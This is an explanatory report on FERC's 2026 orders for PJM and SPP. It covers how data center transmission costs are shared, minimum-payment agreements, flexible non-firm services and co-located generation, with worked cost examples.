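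Elsewhere, FERC wrote that the contribution should be "commensurate with the costs incurred" to provide the service, including network upgrades. That could mean the full $48 million. Van Ness Feldman instead reads the minimum as a contribution to the cost of running the existing grid, on top of any upgrades charged directly to the load. FERC said other methods might be acceptable, so the operators have considerable room to choose.

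If the $48 million minimum applies only when a project falls short, existing customers would pay $17 million more if the data center opened but nothing extra if it never did. An operator could avoid this by requiring the supplier to pay at least $48 million every year, including years when the data center runs at full demand. FERC did not propose that. It described the minimum as protection for when a large load "does not materialize as planned or is not developed at all."

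FERC also did not say who should pay for a data center's gradual start. If the minimum covers all 500 MW from the first day, the supplier bears that cost, but if the minimum rises with the data center's planned growth, existing customers bear it. FERC said only that the method could account for the difference in timing.

A minimum payment also does not help after the agreement ends. In their *Supplemental Comments* (2026), the Joint Consumer Advocates, who officially represent utility customers in Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey, object that data centers sign service agreements far shorter than the life of the equipment. If a data center closes after a 15-year agreement and the line lasts 40 years, other customers could pay the rest of the line's cost.

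### Who signs the agreement

PJM would sign the agreement with the transmission owner and the data center's supplier, which is the transmission customer. FERC chose to bind the supplier rather than the data center because FERC does not regulate retail sales. The supplier would need a matching promise from the data center, or it could owe money for a project that someone else cancelled.

At $31 million a year, a 15-year agreement would commit a supplier to more than $460 million, enough to worry a small one. FERC wants the agreement to require enough collateral or other financial security to cover what the supplier owes, but it would let the supplier count security that the data center has already posted under a retail contract. In states where customers can switch suppliers, the operators will also have to decide what happens to the agreement when a data center switches.

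Some transmission owners already contract directly with data centers. In March 2026, FERC approved five such agreements between data center developers and Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago. According to Orrick, the agreements generally include a minimum revenue commitment, payments to cover any shortfall, and termination fees. The financial security required has been substantial, often based on the expected cost of serving the load for ten years.

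FERC asked whether a contract like this could replace the supplier's agreement if it protected other transmission customers at least as well. The replacement would spare the companies from posting security twice for the same risk and place the obligation on the company that decides whether to build.

The payments protect other customers only if they reduce what those customers owe, so FERC expects owners to credit them toward their revenue requirements. In the example, if the data center never arrived and its supplier paid $31 million, the owner would collect $617 million from everyone else. Without the credit, it could collect the full $648 million from them and keep the $31 million as well. FERC suggested that owners show the credits in a separate worksheet with their yearly rate filings so that others can check them.

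Commissioner Chang warned that agreements of this kind may not protect other customers enough if the revenue guarantee is "untethered" from the actual cost of serving a particular load. The $17 million in the example illustrates her concern, because a guarantee based only on megawatts would be the same whether the upgrades cost $10 million or $100 million a year.

### A public record of upgrades

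PJM already publishes a list of transmission projects with their cost, status and main purpose. But an entry might give the purpose only as load growth, without showing whether the load is a data center or a new suburb. FERC wants PJM to publish the following in one place, in a form that people can search and filter:

- the total large load that customers have proposed, for the region and for each zone;
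- the upgrades planned for each request, by type of equipment;
- the estimated cost of those upgrades.

State regulators had asked for this kind of information. At a meeting with FERC in February 2026, the chair of Iowa's commission said that if states can't see what drives a cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer." With the record, a state commission could see that $48 million of a utility's transmission charge came from one data center and put that amount in the rate for data centers rather than the rate for households.

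The requirement covers only upgrades that transmission owners plan locally. FERC left out regional projects because their planning already has to meet other federal requirements, including a search for more efficient alternatives. That limits the record's value, since some of the largest sums in dispute are for regional lines. FERC also didn't say how to attribute the cost of an upgrade that has several causes. If an owner replaces a 50-year-old line with a bigger one that also serves a data center, the owner could reasonably report all, part or none of the cost.

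The record would need frequent updates to show which projects are still going ahead. To assign the cost of new generation, the Energy Department has urged PJM to do something similar by continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

### How strong is the evidence that costs are shifting?

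Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, said that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone in Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Buckeye pays transmission charges and wants to pay less of this cost. FERC reported the figure in its order without endorsing it.

At Buckeye's ratio, upgrades for a 500 MW data center would require a $600 million investment. If the owner collected 12% of that each year, which is a rough assumption, the yearly cost would be $72 million. That is 50% more than in the worked example, so if Buckeye is right, the example does not exaggerate the problem.

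Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Meyer and colleagues cite PJM's independent market monitor, which linked $1.4 billion of regional upgrades in a single round of planning to northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley." They also cite the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which says data centers created most of the need for almost $12 billion of regional projects that PJM advanced in 2024 and 2025. The office also counted 130 local projects to connect data centers between 2022 and 2024. Because the office represents customers who pay some of these costs, the monitor's narrower figure is the more cautious one to use.

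PJM has since approved a transmission plan costing $11.8 billion, a figure easily confused with Buckeye's. EUCI quotes PJM as saying that its west-to-east lines are heavily used because of both large loads and reduced generating capacity in the east, so it is hard to attribute the whole plan to data centers. EUCI also puts PJM's transmission costs in 2024 at $13.9 billion, or 32% of total wholesale power costs.

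These figures show that data centers are responsible for a lot of spending, but not how much of it other customers will pay. A new data center pays its share of both new and old lines. Much of the grid needs replacing anyway. Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of transmission infrastructure is near or past the end of its useful life. Measuring the costs shifted to other customers would require comparing what each data center pays with what those customers would have paid without it. The public record would supply some of the data for that comparison.

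### State tariffs and their limits

Many states have adopted special retail tariffs that typically require a data center to sign a long contract, pay a minimum bill even if it uses little power, post security, and pay a fee if it leaves early. Meyer and colleagues expect these tariffs to remain the main way to make data centers' promises to pay enforceable.

These tariffs protect the retail customers of the utility that serves the data center, but others in the same zone also pay that utility's transmission rate. Suppose a town's own electric utility accounts for 1,000 MW of the 10,000 MW in the worked example. If the data center never arrives, the town owes an extra $4.8 million a year. The utility serving the data center may collect a minimum bill from the developer under its state tariff, but the town benefits only if that money reduces the transmission revenue requirement.

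Public power utilities and cooperatives made this point in their comments to FERC. The American Public Power Association warned that wholesale customers could face "massive costs" if forecast demand does not appear. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS), which represents utilities that depend on others' transmission lines, said FERC should not rely on voluntary agreements, though it cited a good one in which AES Ohio promised to credit payments from an Amazon data center to its transmission revenue requirement.

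Kansas regulators said their state's tariff for large loads requires minimum payments toward transmission but cannot protect customers from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers elsewhere that are never built. FERC's cost recovery agreement may not protect them either. FERC said it did not intend to change or question existing methods for dividing regional costs. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order fails to address how the costs of network upgrades are allocated (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

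Virginia has gone further than requiring a minimum bill. On July 31, 2026, its State Corporation Commission ruled that data centers must pay for transmission facilities built solely to serve them, and gave Dominion 90 days to propose a new way of assigning the costs. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) reports that Dominion and the data center industry had objected. The council, a campaign group that testified in the case, welcomed the ruling but noted that it does not cover projects the commission has already approved.

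The Virginia ruling applies most clearly to a substation or short line that serves one campus. The commission left open whether data centers should also pay for wider upgrades, which the council says will cost billions of dollars more. The ruling concerns retail rates, so it does not change the transmission rate that wholesale customers in Dominion's zone pay.

### Should data centers pay more than the shared rate?

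Under FERC's long-standing policy, a utility may charge a new customer either the shared rate with the upgrade costs included or the cost of the upgrades alone, whichever is higher. FERC prohibits charging both, a practice the industry calls "and" pricing. The June orders keep most upgrade costs in the shared rate.

Some parties asked FERC to drop the ban on "and" pricing. FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, proposed that data centers pay their share of the existing grid plus a separate "expansion rate" for their upgrades. Each data center would sign a contract for at least 15 years and post security equal to the unrecovered cost. Once it had paid for the upgrades, they would become part of the shared grid. FERC already allows a similar approach for natural gas pipelines, where it introduced separate expansion pricing so that existing customers wouldn't subsidize new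 ones.

If the 500 MW data center arrives as planned, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Data center's supplier pays each year | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rate, including upgrades | $31 million | $17 million more |
| Upgrade cost only | $48 million | No change |
| Upgrade cost plus a share of the existing grid | $77 million | $29 million less |

The Joint Consumer Advocates, whose offices often oppose the utility's rate increases, endorsed FirstEnergy's plan. They argued that a data center should pay for both the existing grid and its own upgrades because it uses both. WIRES, a group that promotes transmission investment, had warned that charging data centers only for upgrades could also shift costs to other customers, because data centers would no longer help pay for the existing grid.

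The main argument against "and" pricing is that a new customer would pay twice for growth, once for its own expansion and again for a share of past expansions, whose cost earlier customers had shared among themselves. Another objection is that a line built for one data center may also make the grid more reliable for its neighbors. This objection is weaker for a dedicated substation than for a large regional line.

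Maven Solutions raised a different objection, telling FERC that FirstEnergy's plan was a way for transmission owners to maximize the investment on which they earn a return. FirstEnergy has that incentive, but so does any owner that builds a line and recovers the cost through the shared rate.

TAPS suggested that the data center pay for upgrades in advance. The data center could earn the money back through credits only if it used the grid enough over time to cover the cost. This would protect other customers if the project failed and leave less to recover from a bankrupt developer. But it would require more cash at the start, which is easier for Google or Amazon to provide than for a small developer.

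Moving from the shared rate to FirstEnergy's method would cost the data center in the example about $46 million more a year. A 500 MW site costs roughly $15 billion to build, so the extra charge is unlikely to determine whether it gets built. The charge might be much harder to afford for the owner of a factory that has the same demand but costs less to build.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

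On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to pay for all new power delivery upgrades their data centers require, and for the power and infrastructure brought online for them, whether or not they use it. They also agreed to build or buy new generation.

The pledge is voluntary, and companies can withdraw at any time, according to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*. Enforcement would have to come from contracts with utilities and from regulators. Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative told the outlet that utilities are not charging data centers the full cost of upgrades because the utilities want to attract data centers and profit from their growth. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents the large investor-owned utilities,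 praised the pledge. The Data Center Coalition said its members were committed to paying their full energy costs.

In July, more than 200 other utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In an addendum to the July version, 23 governors promise to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible." The governors of Virginia and Pennsylvania are not among them.

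The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) credits the pledge with large savings, including about $2 billion for Entergy's customers in Mississippi from an agreement with Amazon. It gives no calculations, and the Mississippi figure covers more than transmission.

Commissioner Rosner said that cost recovery agreements would help ensure that data centers honor their commitments. But FERC's agreement may guarantee less than companies pledged to pay. In the worked example, a company that kept its pledge would cover all $48 million of the yearly upgrade cost, while a minimum based on megawatts and the shared rate would guarantee only $31 million. The Joint Consumer Advocates said FirstEnergy's plan would put the pledge into effect for transmission.

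A company may agree to pay for grid upgrades but still dispute the terms. In Wisconsin, Microsoft objected to agreements on transmission payments that the transmission owner ATC and its affiliate Wisconsin Electric had negotiated without it. Microsoft told FERC that it was "fully committed" to paying for infrastructure but that the agreements contained errors and contradictions, according to Utility Dive. Similar disputes could arise under FERC's proposal because a supplier and a transmission owner could agree on a minimum payment that the data center would ultimately have to cover.

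## Can a data center connect sooner by agreeing to limit its use?

A data center can probably connect sooner by agreeing to limit its use if the grid has spare capacity for most of the year and the grid operator offers a service that uses it. A data center that cuts its demand in the few hours when the lines are full may be able to start before its network upgrades are finished, or avoid some of them. SPP gained such a service in June 2026. PJM was still writing the terms of three others, which FERC had ordered for data centers beside power plants and now wants to extend to other large loads.

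### What FERC proposed for flexible loads

FERC calls a large load "flexible" if it is not co-located with generation and is "willing and able" to limit what it takes from the grid under certain conditions. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appears to be unlawful because it has no transmission service that suits such loads. FERC did not propose to require any data center to be flexible. It wrote that the existing services remain reasonable options, so a developer who wants firm power around the clock can still ask for it and wait for the upgrades.

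According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, FERC required each of the six operators to explain whether its tariff is lawful without services like PJM's, but allowed for regional variation.

A power line near a new site may be full on a few hot afternoons and have room nearly all the rest of the year. If engineers can count on the site to use less power on those afternoons, the existing line may be enough.

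A data center cannot make this choice alone, because its supplier buys the transmission service. In the PJM case, FERC noted that a load cannot force its supplier to take a service the supplier does not want. A developer would therefore need to agree on the service with its supplier in the retail contract.

### The three services designed for PJM

The services come from FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), the December decision on co-location in PJM. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, settled many of the terms and opened the services to loads with generators behind their own meters. The table shows the terms after that order. Capacity charges pay generators to be available when demand is highest.

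| | Interim network service | Firm contract demand service | Non-firm contract demand service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Network service on a non-firm basis during construction of upgrades | A fixed number of megawatts at any time | A reserved number of megawatts when the grid has room |
| When PJM can cut it | Before firm service, and before paid demand response in the run-up to an emergency | Only when it would also cut ordinary network service | Before firm service, and before the same demand response |
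| How long it lasts | Until the upgrades are complete, then it becomes network service | At least one year, with 42 months' notice to leave | PJM has to propose a minimum term |
| Transmission charge | Full network rate | Full network rate on the contracted amount | A lower maximum rate, or discounts |
| Capacity charge | None | On the contracted amount | None |

All three also include administrative charges and some costs of rearranging generation around crowded lines. Customers also pay for regulation, which keeps supply and demand matched from second to second, and for black start, which uses plants that can restart the grid after a blackout. The charges for these two services are based on the site's total demand, even if the site draws little power from the grid.

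Interim service is available only if PJM decides that it can provide some without endangering the grid. *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders* (Stanisz, 2026), a presentation by one of PJM's lawyers, stresses that interim service is "not a right" but an option to seek the service. FERC gave PJM more discretion over the studies for this service than over those for the other two because the arrangement is temporary. The customer pays the full transmission rate for an inferior service but does not pay the capacity charge. In return, PJM may cut the customer's service when the region is short of generation as well as when the lines are full.

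Contract demand service is meant for a site that will stay flexible. PJM proposed requiring a co-located data center to reserve enough service for its whole demand, and allowing it to use non-firm service only while its own generator was out of order. FERC rejected both limits. A customer may reserve any amount, including zero, and may ask for non-firm service every day.

The transmission owners proposed the same maximum price for firm and non-firm service, with possible discounts later. FERC rejected this because non-firm customers get less. It added that a lower price encourages them to use lines that would otherwise have spare capacity, and that their payments reduce what firm customers owe. NOVEC, an electric cooperative in northern Virginia, called this a subsidy. It argued that in uncrowded areas a data center could pay the lower rate and almost never have its service cut. FERC replied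 that it intended this result, because unused capacity would earn nothing.

Customers also cannot move demand from firm to non-firm contract service for five years. Without this limit, a data center could drop its firm contract whenever it expected capacity prices to rise, after PJM had already bought generation on its behalf. Customers can move from non-firm to firm service, but only after a new study and any upgrades it requires.

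FERC set no maximum on the number of hours a year that PJM could cut either non-firm service, and it let PJM leave the exact triggers to its manuals and individual service agreements. Two clean energy associations, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, had asked for forecasts of how often cuts would happen in each zone and how long they would last. They warned that customers would otherwise default to ordinary network service. FERC instead proposed that PJM publish the frequency and size of cuts in a yearly report. The report could help later customers, but the first ones will have to sign without it, and their lenders may find the risk hard to price.

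### Equipment and penalties

For all three services, the site needs equipment that keeps its power draw within the approved level. For example, a controller could monitor the meter, start batteries or slow the servers as demand nears the limit, and disconnect part of the site if that fails. The customer may propose its own design, but PJM and the transmission owner must approve it, and the customer must pay for the studies. If the design relies on a special protection scheme, which acts automatically when it detects a problem on the grid, the scheme needs a complete backup.

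PJM had also wanted firm and non-firm power to reach a site over separate cables. FERC found no good reason for this. Software could, for example, treat the first 350 MW on a cable as firm and the rest as non-firm.

The penalties are strict:

- **Ignoring an instruction to cut demand:** PJM ends the service agreement after the second failure.
- **Faulty control equipment:** PJM suspends service for up to 120 days after the first failure and ends the agreement after the second.
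- **Drawing more than the reserved amount:** The customer pays twice the firm contract rate for each hour in which it exceeds its limit during at least one five-minute interval. Repeated violations bring additional daily, weekly, monthly or yearly charges.

A customer that loses its agreement may return to ordinary network service, but only after any necessary upgrades are finished, which could take years. Even a suspension would be costly. If the owner of a $15 billion, 500 MW site depreciates it evenly over five years, 120 idle days would cost about $1 billion in depreciation.

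PJM had proposed a harsher rule that would disqualify a customer for ignoring a single instruction. A group of co-location developers argued that losing service was a disproportionate penalty for any violation, especially a harmless equipment fault. Constellation preferred SPP's approach, which penalizes customers only for exceeding their reserved capacity. FERC decided that financial penalties alone would not deter violations, since PJM runs the grid assuming that the controls work. That seems fair, because a company could lose more by idling its computers than by paying a fine.

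### When PJM's services could start

PJM proposed to begin all three services on June 1, 2029, because it had already fixed the demand forecast for the preceding capacity auction and its software cannot yet distinguish loads by type of service. FERC found this explanation too vague and told PJM to reconsider the date, particularly for the two services that require no capacity purchases. Constellation wanted interim service in the tariff by October 2026 so that customers could use it by June 2027.

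If PJM kept its date, a data center finished in mid-2028 would have to wait a year for the service, which is meant to speed up connection. However, PJM said it was willing to accept applications earlier.

National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) notes that many details depend on PJM's later filings. According to Stanisz, PJM asked in July for more time on some of them. It planned to make a partial filing first and file the rest in November, around the same time as its wider proposal for large loads.

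### SPP's conditional service

SPP calls its version conditional high impact large load service. FERC describes the service as "as-available," meaning SPP delivers power when conditions allow and can interrupt it otherwise. Customers can keep the service for at most seven years, a limit meant to push them to secure the generation and upgrades they need for long-term firm service.

SPP's service can cover a shortage of generation or transmission lines. FERC did not allow PJM's interim service to cover a shortage of generation, so that service ends once the upgrades are complete, even if the region still has too few power plants.

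SPP's service can also cover just part of a site, so a data center could presumably have firm service for most of its demand and conditional service for the rest. This may be harder with PJM's interim service because FERC does not let customers combine ordinary network service with any of the three new services.

Seven years would be enough time to complete many upgrades, but a developer waiting for a major line that takes ten years would need another arrangement for the last three.

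### A 500 MW site with room for 350 MW

Suppose a developer plans a 500 MW data center where the grid can firmly carry only 350 MW at the peak. The site will be ready in two years and the upgrades in five. The transmission rate is $60,000 per megawatt a year, as in the earlier cost example, and capacity costs an assumed $120,000. If FERC extends PJM's services to flexible loads on the same terms, the developer's main choices look like this:

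| Choice | Full 500 MW available | What PJM can cut outside emergencies | Yearly transmission charge | Yearly capacity charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for network service | From year 5 | Nothing | $30 million | $60 million |
| Interim network service | From year 2, when the grid has room | Apparently all 500 MW | $30 million | None until year 5 |
| 350 MW firm and 150 MW non-firm contract | From year 2, when the grid has room | 150 MW | $21 million, plus less than $9 million | $42 million |

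**Waiting** is the simplest option for running the computers, but it takes three more years. The developer could open 350 MW of the site in year 2 with ordinary service and add the rest in year 5, but 150 MW of planned computing would still go unused for those three years.

**Interim service** suits a developer who wants firm power eventually. If the whole site is on interim service, though, PJM can cut all of its power, even though the grid has firm capacity for 350 MW. The owner therefore needs a plan for losing 500 MW at once.

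**The permanent contract** protects the first 350 MW. Batteries cannot supply the other 150 MW all year, because they have to recharge and a site already drawing its full 350 MW has no spare power to charge them. Non-firm service would therefore supply the extra 150 MW in most hours, and batteries or reduced computing would cover the remaining hours.

Batteries that could supply 150 MW for four hours would cost about $150 million, or 1% of the cost of the site, at an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour. During a longer cut, the site would have to run generators or do less computing.

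The contract could also lower other customers' costs. In the earlier example, upgrades for a 500 MW data center cost existing customers an extra $17 million a year. If a 350 MW contract made all those upgrades unnecessary, the zone's $600 million revenue requirement would spread over 10,350 MW instead of 10,000 MW. Existing customers would pay about $20 million a year less than before the data center connected, and any non-firm payments would lower their costs further.

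The permanent contract might not be the fastest option, however. FERC told PJM to study requests for firm contract service in groups with other new requests, which can take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC wants for large loads. FERC did not clearly reconcile the two timetables. If the group study took three years, the contract would save the developer only two years.

### How much flexibility exists?

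FERC based its finding on comments from companies and advocates, many of whom would benefit from flexible service. Researchers have tried to measure the potential of such service.

The best-known estimate comes from Duke University. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, took several years of hourly demand data for 22 areas that make up about 95% of the country's peak. They added a constant new load to each area and calculated how much of its energy they would have to cut to keep total demand below the area's past seasonal peaks. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy:

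| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load that fits | Average hours with some cut each year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The cuts are usually partial. Losing 0.25% of annual use equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but the researchers spread the loss over 85 hours. With cuts of 0.5%, they found room in PJM for about 18 GW of new load, which is 60% of the 30 GW that PJM's board expected data centers to add by 2030.

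These figures are an upper range for planners to investigate, because the method leaves out much of what limits a real connection. It assumes that a region that once met a certain peak could meet it again at any hour of the same season, even if power plants have since closed or are down for repairs. It also ignores bottlenecks inside each region, so a region with 18 GW of room may have none at the substation near a developer's land.

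PJM similarly told FERC that its transmission system does not have a lot of unused capacity and that non-firm loads would push lines closer to their limits. FERC called the second claim speculative and noted that PJM could keep a larger safety margin when deciding how much non-firm service to grant. Neither PJM nor FERC offered the site-by-site figures that would settle the matter.

*Flexible Data Centers*, a later study by Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab (2025), modeled individual sites in PJM's area. It estimated that data centers could open three to five years sooner if they combined a flexible connection with their own capacity. The estimate is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it covers only a few sites, and Camus sells software for managing flexible connections.

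Trials show that computers can cut their power use on request, at least on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours when electricity demand was high. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the urgent ones. The cluster would have drawn well under 1 MW, so a 500 MW site would draw more than 500 times as much power. The cut was also slightly smaller than the 30% the site in the example would need, though batteries could make up the difference.

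Google went beyond trials in August 2025, when it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine learning work when their grids are under strain. Google controls both the data centers and much of the work inside them. A company that rents space to other firms has less control, because its tenants decide when their computers run.

### Extreme weather, diesel engines and idle chips

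The average cut in the Duke estimates lasts about two hours, but a severe storm can leave the grid short of power for much longer. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM lost nearly a quarter of its generating capacity to breakdowns and fuel problems. A four-hour battery would run out early in such an event and might not be able to recharge before the next peak. The site would then have to reduce its computing or run generators, so a developer should plan for the worst few days rather than the average cut.

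Most data centers have diesel generators for blackouts. Running them whenever the grid supply is cut back would add nitrogen oxides and soot to the air, often on hot days when smog is already bad. Air permits also commonly limit how long these generators may run outside emergencies. Batteries and slower computing avoid the problem during short cuts, and cleaner gas generators are another option for long ones. FERC required equipment that limits a site's draw from the grid but largely let the customer choose among these methods. State and local air regulators will therefore strongly influence whether flexible service leads to more diesel use.

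Developers may object most to idling expensive chips. If the 500 MW site's $15 billion cost is written off over five years, it comes to about $340,000 an hour, of which the flexible 150 MW accounts for about $100,000. Each year, turning off all 150 MW for 85 hours would waste about $9 million, while leaving it unused to wait for upgrades would waste $900 million. On these assumptions, flexibility is worth it even if the cuts last many times longer than expected.

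The calculation is less favorable if a partial cut disrupts the whole site. When thousands of chips train one model together, turning off 30% of them can stop the rest. An operator can reduce this loss by slowing all the chips or saving the model's progress before a pause, but needs some warning to do either. PJM told FERC that it must be able to cut non-firm loads with little or no notice, so batteries are valuable even for a site with plenty of work that can wait.

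Other industries may find this harder. A group of industrial customers and Amtrak told FERC that many traditional large loads cannot shut off immediately if their own generation fails. A factory may need hours to stop a process safely, so the new services could mostly benefit data centers.

Commissioner Chang (2026) was concerned that the services could shift costs to other customers, and said she would consider changes if that happened. A data center that reserves little or no transmission still relies on the grid to keep its own generator synchronized. National Law Review reports that FERC found too little evidence to justify an extra charge for this reliance, but invited new filings if problems appeared.

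PJM's market monitor doubted that non-firm contract service could work on a large scale. It argued that if most data centers chose the service, the system would become unmanageable and the service would seldom be available. FERC replied that frequent cuts are a normal risk of non-firm service, and that customers who cannot accept them should buy firm service. This reasoning is sound on pricing, but a developer who expects 85 hours of cuts could face many more after several neighbors sign similar contracts. The developer might then have to wait years for the upgrades needed to make its service firm.

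## What does a data center gain from generation built beside it?

FERC's June orders ask the grid operators for clear terms for data centers that bring their own generation, but do not require data centers to bring it. A power plant next door can spare a developer some network upgrades and the wait for them, and can lower the transmission bill. But the data center still needs the grid unless it can manage without grid power when the plant stops.

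### Three arrangements

A co-located load connects on the generator's side of the point where the generator meets the grid. For example, a data center might run a cable to the switchyard of a nuclear plant. The plant keeps its grid connection and can sell the power the data center doesn't use.

A customer with its own grid connection can add generation behind its meter. For example, a factory that buys power from its utility might install gas turbines on its own land and buy less. Under PJM's tariff, a generator is behind the meter only if its power reaches the load without using the transmission system. Any part of the generator that the owner commits to PJM as capacity, or whose output the owner sells elsewhere, does not count.

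An electrically proximate load receives its power over a small part of the grid. For example, a gas plant and a data center might each have a substation, with one more substation between them. In the PJM order, FERC suggested that a large load is close enough if it and the generator affect the rest of the grid as though both were at the same substation. FERC gave a distance of up to two substations as an example and said that an operator could propose a tighter limit.

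Co-location and behind-the-meter generation can look physically identical. Two groups of industrial customers argued that behind-the-meter generation only reduces a retail customer's demand, while co-location affects the wholesale system. FERC pointed out that the same groups had earlier said both affect the transmission system in the same way.

### The PJM case from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, PJM published non-binding guidance recommending that all co-located loads take firm transmission service, reasoning that they are "electrically connected and synchronized" to the grid. If a load declined the service, its generator had to give up some of its rights to supply capacity to the region.

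Transmission owners handled the requests differently. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, was a party to an agreement for the Susquehanna nuclear plant under which the co-located load would never draw power from PJM's grid. Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, allegedly delayed similar requests from Constellation because it thought the loads first needed to arrange transmission or distribution service. In November 2024, Constellation complained to FERC that PJM had no rules for a data center that Constellation considered fully isolated from the grid. Exelon and FirstEnergy blamed Constellation for the delay, saying it had violated Illinois law by trying to avoid retail service requirements.

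On February 20, 2025, FERC combined this complaint with a new show cause case and gave PJM and its transmission owners 30 days to respond. PJM conceded that its tariff did not address these arrangements, which made the tariff hard to defend.

On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff was unlawful because it lacked clear rules for generators that serve co-located loads and offered no transmission service for co-located loads willing to limit their use of the grid. FERC also found the rules on behind-the-meter generation unlawful because they let customers with large generators avoid too much of the transmission charge. It ordered PJM to create the three services that limit what a load takes from the grid.

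The December order also requires a plant owner to name an eligible customer that will take transmission service for the co-located load, even if that customer reserves 0 MW. An owner unwilling to name one can disconnect its plant from PJM and serve the data center as an electrical island, according to the National Law Review.

Another problem is that the power an existing plant diverts to a data center no longer reaches other customers. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that the plant may not withdraw capacity from the grid until all required upgrades are in service, and that its owner must pay their full cost. These rules protect the transmission system, but the upgrades do not replace the lost generation.

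FERC then accepted PJM's procedures for new plants on April 16 but rejected its revised definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). Under these procedures, a plant may request a grid connection smaller than its full output, and PJM studies the upgrades needed at the requested level, according to Van Ness Feldman. The owner of a 500 MW plant beside a 400 MW data center could therefore ask to send only 100 MW to the grid.

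On June 18, 2026, FERC upheld most of its December ruling but made two changes for loads with generation behind their own meters. These loads may now use the three new services, and some plants that produce both heat and power are exempt from the new limits on netting. Opponents can now take the December ruling to court.

### Does a co-located data center still use the grid?

Suppose a 400 MW data center runs entirely on the power plant next door and draws no power from the PJM grid. LS Power, a generation and transmission developer, argued in 2024 that some loads like this receive no interstate transmission service, and that any grid services involved benefit the generator. On this view, the data center would owe nothing for transmission or other grid services.

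Exelon and FirstEnergy replied that the data center always depends on the grid. The grid corrects small mismatches between the plant and the load, supports voltage, and can supply backup power when the plant fails. It also gives the plant a market for its surplus. The utilities thought the argument was strongest for nuclear plants, which must have a grid connection under their federal licenses and cannot adjust their output to follow a data center's demand. They wanted every co-located load to pay the full network rate.

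Several groups also worried that costs would shift to other customers. Northeastern REMC, a rural electric cooperative, warned that if data centers could subtract their own generation from their demand, they could avoid most or all of the charges while still relying on the grid. Earthjustice, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club argued that even the full network rate might be too low. In their example, a 1,000 MW data center would contribute only $203 million toward a $5.08 billion set of transmission projects. The example overstates the gap, since one data center would hardly have caused the need for all the projects, but utilities and consumer advocates have raised the same general concern about shared rates. FERC declined to address that concern in this case.

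Industrial customers took the opposite side, relying on FERC decisions from 2003 and 2004 that based transmission charges on a customer's actual use of the grid. Unlike the consumer advocates who sided with the utilities, Pennsylvania's Office of Consumer Advocate filed in support of the industrial customers' request, but FERC rejected the filing because the office was not a party at that stage.

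FERC separated the charges for these services. A co-located load always benefits from regulation and black start, so its supplier pays for those based on the load's total demand. Transmission charges, however, may apply only to the megawatts reserved. Since the required controls keep the load's draw from the grid within that amount, PJM does not have to plan lines or buy generating capacity for the rest of its demand.

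At the $60,000 per megawatt used in earlier examples, the choices for a 400 MW data center with its own 400 MW plant look like this:

| Arrangement | Megawatts billed | Yearly transmission charge | Firm supply from the grid if the plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service on total demand | 400 | $24 million | 400 MW |
| Network service under the old netting rules | 0, if the plant runs at the peak | Nothing | 400 MW |
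| Network service under the new netting limit | 350 | $21 million | 400 MW |
| Firm contract for 100 MW | 100 | $6 million | 100 MW |
| Reservation of 0 MW | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The second row shows why FERC changed the netting rules. PJM had to serve the full 400 MW whenever the plant failed, but it left that demand out of its planning, and other customers paid for the lines. The rules did little harm with the much smaller loads that PJM told FERC it had designed them for, "like a warehouse with solar panels."

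A customer on network service may now subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its load at one location. Customers with a contract in place by December 18, 2025, can keep the old rules until the contract ends, and FERC allowed a three-year transition for others. The exemption for combined heat and power plants applies if the load stops when the generator does. A factory that needs steam from its own plant could qualify because it would not draw replacement power from the grid, but a data center usually could not because its computers can run on power from any source.

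The table leaves out capacity charges. At the $120,000 per megawatt assumed earlier, a data center that reserved nothing would avoid $48 million a year. But the plant's owner could not sell the same capacity to PJM, and would lose roughly as much revenue. If one company owned both the data center and the plant, that loss would offset most of the saving, so the lower transmission charge is the clearer gain.

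FERC's compromise seems reasonable for a data center that can stay off the grid. But it doesn't fully address the services the utilities listed, since it includes no separate charge for keeping a co-located generator synchronized.

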